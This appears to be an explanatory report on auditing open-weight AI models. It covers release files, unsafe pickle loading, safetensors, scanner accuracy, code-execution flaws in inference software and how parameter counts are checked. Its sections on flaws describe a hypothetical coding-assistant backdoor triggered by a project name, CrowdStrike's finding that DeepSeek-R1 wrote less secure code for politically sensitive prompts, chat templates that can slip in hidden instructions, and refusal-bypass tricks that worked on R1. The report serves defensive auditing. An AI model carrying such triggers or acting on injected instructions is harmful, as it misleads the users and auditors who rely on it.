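# Auditing Open AI Models: What Code Review Finds and Why the Weights Stay Opaque

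## What an open model release contains and what an audit asks of it

Generative AI models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of examples and use them to produce text, images or other material. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish the files, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China have released large models this way, as have Meta and Nvidia in the United States. A hospital or a bank that wants to use a published model has good reason to have it audited first. The auditor starts with far more material than an outsider gets from a closed model, though nearly all of it is numbers.

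### The files in a release

Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, is a reasonable example of an open release. Alibaba's Qwen team built it and published it on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as a 16.4-gigabyte folder. Apart from one housekeeping file, the folder contains the following.

| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Five files ending in .safetensors | 16.4 GB together | The weights |
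| model.safetensors.index.json | 32.9 kB | A list of which weights are in which file |
| config.json | 728 bytes | The configuration: the dimensions of the model |
| generation_config.json | 239 bytes | Default settings for choosing each next token |
| tokenizer.json, vocab.json, merges.txt | 15.9 MB together | The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens |
| tokenizer_config.json | 9.73 kB | Tokenizer settings and the chat template |
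| README.md | 16.7 kB | The model card, the developer's own description of the model |
| LICENSE | 11.3 kB | The terms of use |

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine what it does. The five weight files total about 16.4 gigabytes. Qwen's configuration file lists their format as bfloat16, which uses two bytes per number, so they hold about 8.2 billion numbers. The other files total about 16 megabytes, a thousandth of the download, and almost all of that is the tokenizer's vocabulary. That leaves about 70 kilobytes for a person to read.

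The folder contains no model code. The configuration gives only a name and a set of sizes for the architecture, which is the fixed sequence of calculations that uses the weights. The code for that architecture is in Transformers, a software library that Hugging Face maintains, and Qwen warns on the model card that versions before 4.51.0 stop with an error. An auditor who has read every file in the folder has therefore not read the inference software, the program that runs the model. Users can also choose which inference software to use, because the same weights run under Transformers or under vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models to many users.

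The chat template is easy to overlook. It joins the turns of a conversation into the one continuous text that a language model takes in, with markers to show who is speaking. The template can change while the weights stay the same. In *Add assistant mask support to Qwen3-8B*, for instance, a contributor proposed adding a tag to the template, an edit to one small file.

Larger releases can include their own code. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of which are used to process each token, according to DeepSeek (2026). Along with weight files of 13.9 gigabytes each, DeepSeek included a folder of inference code and a folder of scripts for encoding conversations. The August 2026 version uses these encoding scripts in place of a standard chat template. But according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, vLLM has its own built-in version of the encoding, so a user may never run DeepSeek's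 scripts. An auditor has to find out which encoding code the client uses.

### From text to the next token

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits a complete language model into 200 lines of Python. The model learns from 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones. Each letter is a token, numbered from 0 for a to 25 for z, and token 26 marks the start and end of a name, so "emma" becomes 26, 4, 12, 12, 0, 26.

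Suppose the program has read the start marker, e, m and m, and must score what comes next. It looks up the latest m in a table of weights to get a row of 16 numbers. A second table supplies 16 more for the letter's position in the name, and the program adds the two rows. It then multiplies the result by further tables of weights. Some of these are used in the attention step, which mixes in numbers from the earlier letters in proportions that depend on the letters themselves. Others expand the row to 64 numbers and, after the program sets any negative ones to zero, reduce it to 16 again.

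The last table has 27 rows of 16 weights, one row for each token. If x₁ to x₁₆ are the numbers that have come out of the earlier steps, then

score of token i = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢ₁₆x₁₆

To turn the scores into probabilities, the program takes the exponential of each and divides by the total. If a, i and y scored 2, 1 and 0, and all other tokens far less, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program draws one token at those odds, adds it to the text and starts again, until it draws the end marker. (In practice it first divides the scores by a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the odds.)

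The intermediate numbers in the calculation, here the rows of 16 and 64, are called activations. They change with each input, while the model's 4,192 weights stay fixed after training. Qwen3-8B does the same kind of calculation with rows of 4,096 numbers, 36 layers of tables instead of the one in Karpathy's model, and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

Before training, the weights are random. In each round of training, the program predicts the next letter of a real name, measures how little probability it gave the correct letter, and adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. After 1,000 rounds, it produces names like "kamon", "karai" and "vialan". Training doesn't change the code. Readers commenting under Karpathy's published file describe versions they trained on melodies and emoji stories, which produce melodies and emoji stories. An auditor can learn from the code exactly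 how the multiplication is done, but the names or tunes the model produces depend on the data and the weights.

### Open weights and open source

People use "open" for two different kinds of release. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer hasn't published the training data or training code. An open-source model comes with weights, code and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild the model. Definitions differ on how much of the data itself must be public.

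The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make this possible, the developer must provide the parameters and the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This means fully describing all the data, even data the developer cannot share, and listing where to get any that is public or for sale. A separate explanation, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, also counts all legally shareable training data among the required parts. A developer who trained on confidential medical records could still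 qualify without releasing them.

Few well-known models qualify as open-source AI. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open-source network, gave OLMo and Pythia, both from research nonprofits, as examples, and counted Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among the many commercial systems that do not qualify.

DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, shows what open releases usually leave out. Its weights come under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Researchers at the European Open Source AI Index, who check releases item by item, found the weights available and the architecture described in fair detail. They found no training code and little information about the data beyond amounts: 14.8 trillion tokens for the base model and 1.5 million examples for the later training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, contributors concluded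 that the model fails the definition on both code and data, though one noted that a rival scheme from the Linux Foundation classes it as an "Open Model".

DeepSeek opened five code repositories soon afterwards but withheld part of its code and its training datasets, according to ITPro's *‘Awesome for the community’*. By then, engineers at Hugging Face had set out to rebuild the missing training pipeline and data, as they describe in *Open-R1*. DeepSeek's April 2026 model documentation for V4 divides the data for the main training phase into public internet material and licensed datasets, but names no source in either group. The Decoder reported that the technical paper gives some further details.

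### Three questions and three kinds of flaw

Auditors can ask whether the software is safe to run, what the model does on the inputs they try, and what it might do on other inputs.

The software in a release is ordinary code, and security specialists have decades of practice in checking whether such code is safe to run. To find out what the model does on chosen inputs, an auditor writes prompts, runs the model and scores the answers. Predicting what it does on untried inputs is much harder, because there are so many of them. Qwen3-8B's vocabulary allows about 3.5 quadrillion prompts of just three tokens, and the model accepts prompts of tens of thousands of tokens.

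The flaws that auditors look for differ in the same way. A software vulnerability is a flaw in ordinary code that an attacker can use. VentureBeat mentions a DeepSeek database that the security firm Wiz found exposed in January 2025. Connecting to the database and reading its contents was enough to prove the flaw, and DeepSeek could fix it without changing any model weights. A model file that runs commands when opened is also a software vulnerability.

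A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has put into a model, and its trigger is the input that activates it. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs unless a request mentions a particular project name, and then add a security flaw that the attacker can exploit later. The inference software would contain no suspicious code, and no number of tests without the name would reveal the flaw. Auditors would have to guess the name or find traces of the behaviour in the weights or activations.

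Training can produce flaws that nobody intended. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a probable case. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase saying whom the code was for, which had no bearing on the task. Without the phrase, 19 percent of the programs had vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent had severe vulnerabilities. A single answer could not have revealed this pattern, because R1 writes some insecure code regardless of whom it is for. Finding the pattern took 30,250 prompts, covering 121 wordings, and a second language model to grade the results. The grader was right about 91 percent of the time on a sample that a person had also scored.

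The 27.2 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each wording produced 250 answers, so 68 programs were flawed, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. That gap of about 20 programs is not much if CrowdStrike highlighted the Tibetan control system because it was the worst of 121 wordings, as Lawfare suspected. CrowdStrike also found that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned Falun Gong movement led to significantly less secure code. This broader finding does not depend on that one case, but the company published fewer numbers for it.

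This looks like a backdoor because certain words in the prompt lead the model to write worse code. Whether it is one depends on whether someone intended it, which test results cannot settle. CrowdStrike's researchers think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. They suspect a side effect of training it to follow the Chinese government's political line, but say they lack the information to establish the cause. The obvious places to look would be the training data and training code, which DeepSeek did not release. VentureBeat's description of DeepSeek as "weaponizing" Chinese regulation goes well beyond the evidence.

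### What the argument for openness covers

The usual case for openness comes from software. If source code is public, many experts can read it, find mistakes and fix them, and much of the internet runs on code developed this way. In July 2026, a large group of technology companies made the same case for AI in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against early restrictions on open models. The companies wrote that open weights allow a broad community to examine how models behave, identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Fortune's (2026) summary changed this to a claim that more researchers can audit code and patch vulnerabilities.

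Whether the software is safe to run and how the model behaves are separate claims. Public code helps establish whether the software is safe, if somebody reads it. When the security expert Marcus Ranum released an early firewall toolkit, more than 2,000 sites used it, but only ten people sent him comments or fixes. Public code helps very little with assessing the model's behaviour, as Karpathy's 200 lines show.

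Because R1's weights are public, CrowdStrike's researchers could run the model outside DeepSeek's app and online service. It refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a full plan for the answer. The researchers could rule out an external filter and conclude that the refusals came from the weights, which an outsider testing a closed model through its website could not have done.

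Open weights let more people test a model, and some of them will find things the developer missed, but clean results still cover only the prompts they ran. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2025 paper, grants that open weights permit more outside research and testing, and adds that the field also needs openness about methods and evaluations. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, a competitor of the makers of open models, answered the companies' letter within days. In his reply, which Anthropic published, he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Those tests would also show only what a model does on the inputs the testers choose. Amodei has argued elsewhere that researchers will have to see inside models much more clearly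 than they can today to deal with risks such as deception.

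## Checking the code and files that load and run the model

An auditor can learn a good deal about whether a model's software is safe to run without prompting the model. The main danger is that a published model's files may run commands on the computer of anyone who opens them. Those commands could steal passwords or install other programs while the model itself works normally. Outsiders can also attack a server running a model whose files are harmless.

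A flaw found in widely used software normally gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue, and a severity score out of 10. CVE entries list the affected versions, so auditors do part of their work by comparing version numbers. For the rest, they read the weight files, any Python code that comes with the model, the chat template, and the programs that open the files and answer requests.

### Weight files that can run code

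PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, traditionally saves them in pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and Python runs them in order when it loads the file. Most of the instructions create simple values, such as numbers and text, or combine them into larger objects. But some load a function from a Python library and call it. Legitimate files need this to rebuild complicated objects, such as the layers of a network. A malicious file can use it to call a function that runs system commands.

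Pickle files are still common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929, or 9.3 percent. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM were among the publishers, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

A reviewer can use a tool that comes with Python to print a pickle file's instructions without running them, then check which functions the file imports and what it passes to them. Using the safetensors format, described below, is safer than using pickle. If a model comes only as a pickle file, the reviewer can load it with PyTorch's weights_only setting, which blocks any function outside a short approved list.

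INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a critical flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a model file run commands even with weights_only switched on. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out in the advisory reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation treated the setting as safe and that people used it for that reason. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, so an auditor has to check the version as well as the setting.

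Restricted loading also blocks some harmless files. PickleBall, a research tool that works on the same principle, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' tests. A user whose file is blocked will be tempted to turn the protection off.

### How safetensors removes the problem

The Qwen3-8B weight files use safetensors, Hugging Face's replacement for pickle. Each file begins with a header that gives the name, number format, dimensions and position of every table of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory after reading the header. The format has no instruction for fetching or calling a function, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command.

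The program that reads the format could still contain mistakes, so the AI organisations Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had the security company Trail of Bits review it. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes five days' work by two consultants, who ran automated checks, read the code by hand and tested whether randomly generated data survived being saved and reloaded. They reported ten problems, none of high severity. Three were of medium severity, and the other seven were rated low, informational or undetermined.

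The library also didn't check whether a file ended where it should according to its header, so anyone could add data at the end. The consultants made files that were valid both as safetensors and in another format, such as PDF, ZIP or the Keras model format. Two programs could then load different models from the same file, so an auditor might test one model while the client ran the other. Hugging Face changed the library to reject files with extra data.

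Another finding was that a tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run an attacker's code. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a request for confirmation. Suspicious pickle files should therefore be converted on an isolated machine, even though the converted files will be safer.

Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems by the end of April 2023. It left the last one, an informational finding about empty tables, unresolved because PyTorch produces them and a stricter rule would have broken existing models.

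EleutherAI announced the results under the title *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. This is firmer than what the consultants wrote. They warned that a time-limited review does not produce a complete list of flaws, rated the original library's arithmetic and data handling as weak, and examined only one version, from 2023. Even so, a format with nothing to execute is a large improvement over pickle, and the evidence for preferring it is good. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) records that safetensors became a PyTorch Foundation project in April 2026.

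One of the smaller findings was that the library accepted weights that were infinite or weren't valid numbers, which shows how little the format has to do with the model's quality. Hugging Face responded by documenting the behavior.

### What scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face has far too many files for people to inspect, so it runs automatic scanners and shows their results as labels. *4M Models Scanned*, by the security company Protect AI, gives the largest published count. By April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The Next Web (2026) was still citing those figures in May 2026 to support a claim that the problem of malicious models had grown. The figures are weak evidence for that claim because Protect AI flags any code that could run when a model loads, whatever its purpose, so most of the 51,700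 models could be harmless.

More recent figures suggest that nearly all "unsafe" labels are false alarms. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues collected. It labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 files labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. They also found nothing malicious in another 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result.

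JFrog (2025), another security company, had similarly found a year earlier that more than 96 percent of the models labelled unsafe because of pickle scans were false alarms. JFrog was promoting its own scanner at the time, but the later result of 21 out of 21 makes its figure more believable. In both investigations, a common cause of false alarms was getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in pictures, uses getattr to rebuild one of its layers. An attacker could use it too, and a scanner that only checks names can't distinguish harmless uses from malicious ones.

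JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked suspicious, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. It argued that false alarms lead users to ignore the label.

Scanners make mistakes as well. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labeled two malicious test files "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format. A user would reasonably take that label to mean the file had been scanned. The paper also reports that JFrog's scanner marked harmless Keras models as unsafe.

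Qin and colleagues compared their own scanner, DITTO, with three others on 959 harmless pickle files and 92 malicious ones. PickleScan is the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses.

| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
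| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner couldn't process. PickleScan's zero therefore makes it look better than it is, because the figure excludes at least seven malicious files that PickleScan failed to scan. Fickling flags almost everything because it approves only a handful of basic functions.

DITTO follows the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, picks out the steps that matter and uses a language model to check whether they look like ordinary rebuilding. Its accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and older OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that ran a command without doing damage. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The researchers built both the scanner and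 the test collection, so DITTO may do less well on files that others chose.

Malicious files are also much rarer on Hugging Face than in that collection, where they made up 9 percent. If one pickle file in 1,000 were malicious, then at the rates in the table PickleScan would flag about 287 harmless files for every malicious one, and DITTO about seven. An auditor should treat an alarm as a reason to inspect the file. For a file labeled "Safe", an auditor should check which scanner read it and whether that scanner supports the format.

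### Python code that comes with a model

Developers of a new architecture sometimes release it before the Transformers library supports it. They put Python files in the model's repository, and users who turn on a setting called trust_remote_code let the library download and run them. These files can do anything the user's account can do.

A reviewer reads the code like any other program. Code for an architecture should do arithmetic on tables of numbers, and it has little reason to contact other computers, start other programs, read unrelated files or unpack disguised text. The reviewer also checks the configuration, because it can name the code to load. The safe alternative to running the developer's code is to use inference software that has its own version of the architecture and to leave trust_remote_code off. If that isn't possible, the client should run the exact copy that the reviewer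 read, since the developer can change the files online at any time.

Several programs have ignored the setting, so leaving it off has not always been enough. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a case in vLLM where two of the program's own files switched the setting on for parts of a model, even when the user had explicitly turned it off. Version 0.18.0 fixed this. Debian's *CVE-2026-22807* describes an earlier flaw, fixed in version 0.14.0, where vLLM loaded code from the repository at startup without checking the setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a third way for a malicious model to run code in vLLM, through a faulty check in a different part of the loading process. Version 0.22.0 fixed that flaw.

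Hugging Face made a related mistake in diffusers, its library for running image generators, which has about seven million downloads a month. Zaban and Shani (2026) reported in *FaceHugger* that a malicious repository could run code through the library despite the safeguard. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), the developers had put the check in the function that downloads a model, so any route that skipped that function also skipped the check. In version 0.38.0, Hugging Face moved the check to the point where the code loads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates the release to 1 May 2026.

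Given these cases, a reviewer of inference software can look for every place where the program loads code and see whether the check comes immediately before loading. The cases are also a good reason to open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine with no passwords on it, regardless of the settings.

### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program, although it looks like text with gaps to fill. Developers write templates in Jinja, a language with conditions and loops. If the inference software runs a template without restrictions, the template can access the rest of Python and run commands.

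SGLang had this flaw in the part of the server that ranks documents by relevance to a query. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned in April 2026 that the template in a malicious model file could run code on the server. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* rates the severity at 9.8 and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

The fix is to use the sandboxed version of Jinja, which has existed for years and lets a template arrange text but blocks almost everything else. The Hacker News (2026) noted that llama_cpp_python, a package for running models from Python, had the same kind of flaw in 2024, and that vLLM's developers fixed one in late 2025. Perhaps programmers keep making this mistake because a template doesn't look like code.

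The reviewer checks that the inference software uses the sandbox and then reads the template. If a release stores the template inside the weight file, the reviewer has to extract it first. The reviewer needs to read the template because it can add hidden instructions to a conversation even when it runs in a sandbox. Promptfoo lists this risk in its database of attacks on language models.

### Programs that read the files

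A format without instructions can still be dangerous if the program that reads it is carelessly written. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, uses a format called GGUF, which puts the weights, settings and chat template into a single file. The program is written in C and C++, which leave much of the memory management to the programmer.

A typical flaw occurs when the program calculates how much memory to reserve for the tables in a file. It multiplies the dimensions given in the file, and if the result is too big for the type of number that holds it, the number wraps round to a small one, as a car's odometer does after 99,999. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. This crashes the program or, at worst, lets whoever made the file take control of it.

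OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records a flaw of this kind in llama.cpp's GGUF reader. The developers fixed it in July 2025 but missed some places. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a similar overflow that remained in the same source file until build b8146 the following year. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that researchers presented ten more memory flaws in llama.cpp at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026.

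The reviewer looks for sizes that the program reads from the file and checks whether the program validates them before using them. After a fix, the neighbouring code is worth searching for the same mistake. Automated tests can help by feeding the program many damaged files.

The programming language also matters. Dahlgren and colleagues found unchecked multiplication in safetensors too, but its core library is written in Rust, a language designed to prevent writes outside reserved memory, and contained none of the code that suspends those protections. The consultants warned of crashes and unreliable behaviour but gave the library their highest rating for memory safety.

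### Servers

Attackers can target a model running on a server by sending it requests, without persuading anyone to download a file. Many models accept images, so the server also relies on third-party software to decode them. Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a vLLM flaw in which an error message about an invalid image revealed where data sat in the server's memory. Combined with a separate flaw in an image decoder, this small leak could let an attacker run code. vLLM fixed it in version 0.14.1. A review of vLLM's own code would have found only part of the problem, so an auditor also needs a list of all the libraries the server uses, with their versions.

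The most recent serious flaw is in an optional component of llama.cpp that spreads a model's work over several machines. Faisal (2026) reported in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that anyone who could reach this component over the network could crash the server or run code on it without logging in. The developers released a fix on 24 November 2026, two days before the public disclosure. Clients who don't use the component can leave it off.

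How the client sets up the server matters as much as the server's code. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, September 2026) reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 AI services exposed on the internet, only 2 percent of which required a login at the web level. Some may have had other protection or been public on purpose. Auditors who review the source code should also take a few minutes to check who can connect to the server. The usual precautions are to require a login, keep the server software up to date, and limit which other computers the server can contact.

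### AI systems as code reviewers

This reading takes time, and in 2026 AI systems began to do much of it. In January the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, announced twelve flaws. AISLE's AI system had found all of them, according to the company's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*.

Anthropic then used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. After a month, it had found more than 10,000 possible serious flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726, and the projects had fixed 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629.

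That leaves about 4,450 flaws that have been reported to maintainers but, as far as Anthropic knows, not fixed. Techzine reported that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down, because a serious bug takes two weeks on average to fix. The count isn't fully reliable, since VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, checked Anthropic's published entries and found 18 that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. Still, for an auditor, having the latest version of a program with no entries against it in the catalogue is weaker evidence of safety than it was a few years ago.

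AI is also used to review the software around models. DITTO uses a language model to judge weight files. An AI tool may also have found the vLLM flaw that bypassed trust_remote_code at startup. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026) credits the discovery to "bugbunny.ai", which sounds like an AI tool, though the name alone doesn't prove it.

People no longer need specialist skills to search for software flaws. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a website plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 sites used the plugin. Attackers have the same models, so if an auditor leaves a flaw until next year, an attacker may find it before then.

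Running only one AI system over the code would be a mistake. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports an experiment in which the firm Echo gave the same code from three widely used projects to three models: Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The models produced 446 findings, and 121 remained after Echo removed repeats, false alarms and problems that an attacker couldn't reach. Only one of the 121 appeared in all three models' results. Another 20 appeared in two models' results, and the remaining 100 came from a single model each.

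Echo calls those 121 findings potential issues, so some may not be real flaws. If most are, each model missed many flaws that another one found, and there are probably more that none of them found. Either way, a clean report from one AI reviewer is weak evidence that the code has no flaws, and a second reviewer is likely to find something new.

### The DeepSeek-R1 repository

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, reviewed DeepSeek-R1 within days of its release. *DeepSh*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing R1's files with those of DeepSeek-V3, the earlier model on which R1 builds. The team computed a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character in the file does. Three files had the same hash in both repositories: the architecture code, the configuration code, and the index of the weight files. A reviewer who had already read these files for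 V3 would not need to read them again.

The weights were in safetensors format, so opening them carried no known risk of running commands. But the configuration required trust_remote_code, which the reviewers called a cause for concern in itself. They read the Python code in the official repository and found nothing overtly malicious or suspicious.

They warned that DeepSeek could change the code at any moment, so their finding held only for the files they had read. They also warned that it did not cover copies of the model. A search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face already returned more than a thousand models, most of them by other people. Many were legitimate experiments, but any of them could contain different code. An auditor can detect later changes by recording the files' hashes and checking them again before each installation. Hashes, or preferably the developer's signature on the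 files, also help with copies, though they only show that the files are the ones the developer published.

HiddenLayer found no malicious code but still advised against using R1 in any production system, even on a company's own machines. Most of its reasons came from prompting the model rather than reviewing its code. For example, old tricks for getting around refusals worked on R1, and some ordinary requests sent it into long loops.

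### What a clean result means

The client can conclude that the software is probably safe to run in the audited set-up if the auditor finds safetensors weights, no unexplained Python code, a harmless template, current inference software and a server that strangers can't reach. The software may still have flaws that nobody has found yet, and the conclusion needs rechecking whenever the client updates the software or downloads new files.

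Reviewing the code does not show what the model will say or do. V3 and R1 have identical architecture code, yet R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers and the original V3 does not. That difference comes from the weights. The insecure programs that CrowdStrike got from R1 presumably do too, so HiddenLayer could not have found their cause by reading the Python code.

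## What the architecture, configuration and tokenizer tell an auditor

An auditor can read a model's architecture code, configuration and tokenizer in full. Together they show exactly how big the model is and what calculation it performs. They also contain clues to its ancestry and training data, but these are less reliable.

### Counting the weights

Qwen's configuration file for Qwen3-8B gives a width of 4,096 (the length of each token's row of numbers), 36 layers, 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128, a feed-forward width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of 151,936.

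The heads are part of the attention step, in which the model calculates short rows of numbers called queries, keys and values for each token. It compares the token's queries with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each earlier token's values to mix in. Qwen3-8B makes 32 of these comparisons in parallel, and to save memory, four queries share each set of keys and values. The feed-forward step then widens each row to 12,288 numbers and shrinks it again, using three tables of weights, one more than Karpathy's small model.

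The architecture code shows which tables exist, and the configuration gives their dimensions. The rest is multiplication.

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4,096 × (32 × 128) | 16,777,216 |
| Keys | 4,096 × (8 × 128) | 4,194,304 |
| Values | 4,096 × (8 × 128) | 4,194,304 |
| Attention output | (32 × 128) × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Feed-forward step | 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 | 150,994,944 |
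| Scaling weights | 2 × 4,096 + 2 × 128 | 8,448 |
| **One layer** | | **192,946,432** |
| 36 layers | 36 × 192,946,432 | 6,946,071,552 |
| Input embeddings | 151,936 × 4,096 | 622,329,856 |
| Output table | 151,936 × 4,096 | 622,329,856 |
| Final scaling weights | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| **Whole model** | | **8,190,735,360** |

The model looks up each input token's row in an embedding table and uses an output table to score possible next tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists three smaller Qwen3 models that use one table for both. Qwen3-8B has two separate tables, so an auditor who assumed it shared one would count 7.57 billion weights instead of 8.19 billion.

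At two bytes per weight, the total is 16.38 gigabytes, which agrees with the 16.4 gigabytes of weight files in the release. This check is good but coarse, since a tenth of a gigabyte could hold 50 million more weights. For an exact check, the auditor can read the headers of the safetensors files, which should list 399 tables with the dimensions above, 11 for each layer and three outside the layers. The auditor should ask the developer about any table that doesn't match.

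An auditor also needs to check the configuration for missing lines, because the Transformers library fills them in with default values. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists Qwen3 defaults that include 32 layers and a feed-forward width of 22,016, which would make a model of about 12 billion weights. If a size is wrong, the tables usually won't fit and the program stops with an error. But some settings aren't sizes, such as rope_theta, which affects how the model tracks the order of tokens. If its value were wrong, the model would still load normally but give different answers from the same weights.

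### Memory, context length and input types

Qwen3-8B's weights take up 16.4 gigabytes of memory in the published format, or about half that if the client compresses them to one byte each. The inference software normally also stores the keys and values of every token in the conversation so far. These come to 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 numbers per token, or 147,456 bytes at two bytes each. A conversation of 32,768 tokens therefore adds 4.8 gigabytes, and ten such conversations open at once on a server add 48 gigabytes.

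Many larger models use only some of their weights for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the documentation for two open-weight models, lists 116.8 billion weights for the larger model, with 5.1 billion active per token. The server still has to store all 116.8 billion, since different tokens need different weights.

The context length, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, is less clear-cut. Qwen3-8B's configuration allows 40,960 positions, but Qwen Team trained the Qwen3 models on texts of up to 32,768 tokens, and their report lists 128K for this one. The 128K figure depends on YaRN, a method for adjusting how a model encodes position so that it can handle longer texts. The published configuration leaves YaRN off. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), which used Qwen3-8B, likewise gives 32,768 tokens natively and 131,072 with YaRN. None of these numbers measures how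 well the model uses a long document, so an auditor has to test it at the length the client needs.

The configuration lists the model's class as Qwen3ForCausalLM, a text-only design, and has no settings for images or sound. The auditor can therefore skip testing the model itself for attacks hidden in images, but the client's product might still extract text from images and pass it to the model.

### Matching a model to its ancestor

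If a supplier claims to have fine-tuned Qwen3-8B but the configuration lists 40 layers, something is wrong, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add layers. A matching configuration is weaker evidence, since anyone can train new weights for a published design.

The Japanese company Rakuten released RakutenAI 3.0 in March 2026. On the model card, Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open-source community" but named no base model. Developers then found the name "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file, according to KOCPC's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). Rakuten also gives the model's size as 671 billion weights with 37 billion active per token, the same figures that Qwen Team list for DeepSeek-V3. The page for a compressed version, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, describes the architecture as DeepSeek-V3.

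This is conclusive about the design. KOCPC goes further in its headline and calls the model a rebrand. Rakuten probably started from DeepSeek's weights, since training a model of that size from scratch would be expensive, but only a comparison of the weights could confirm it.

Even a comparison of weights can mislead if it covers too few of them. On 1 January 2026, Seokhyun Ko, who heads the South Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from its rival Upstage, was derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, was a 96.8 percent similarity between some of the two models' scaling weights. These weights typically start at 1 and stay positive, so they can look alike even in unrelated models.

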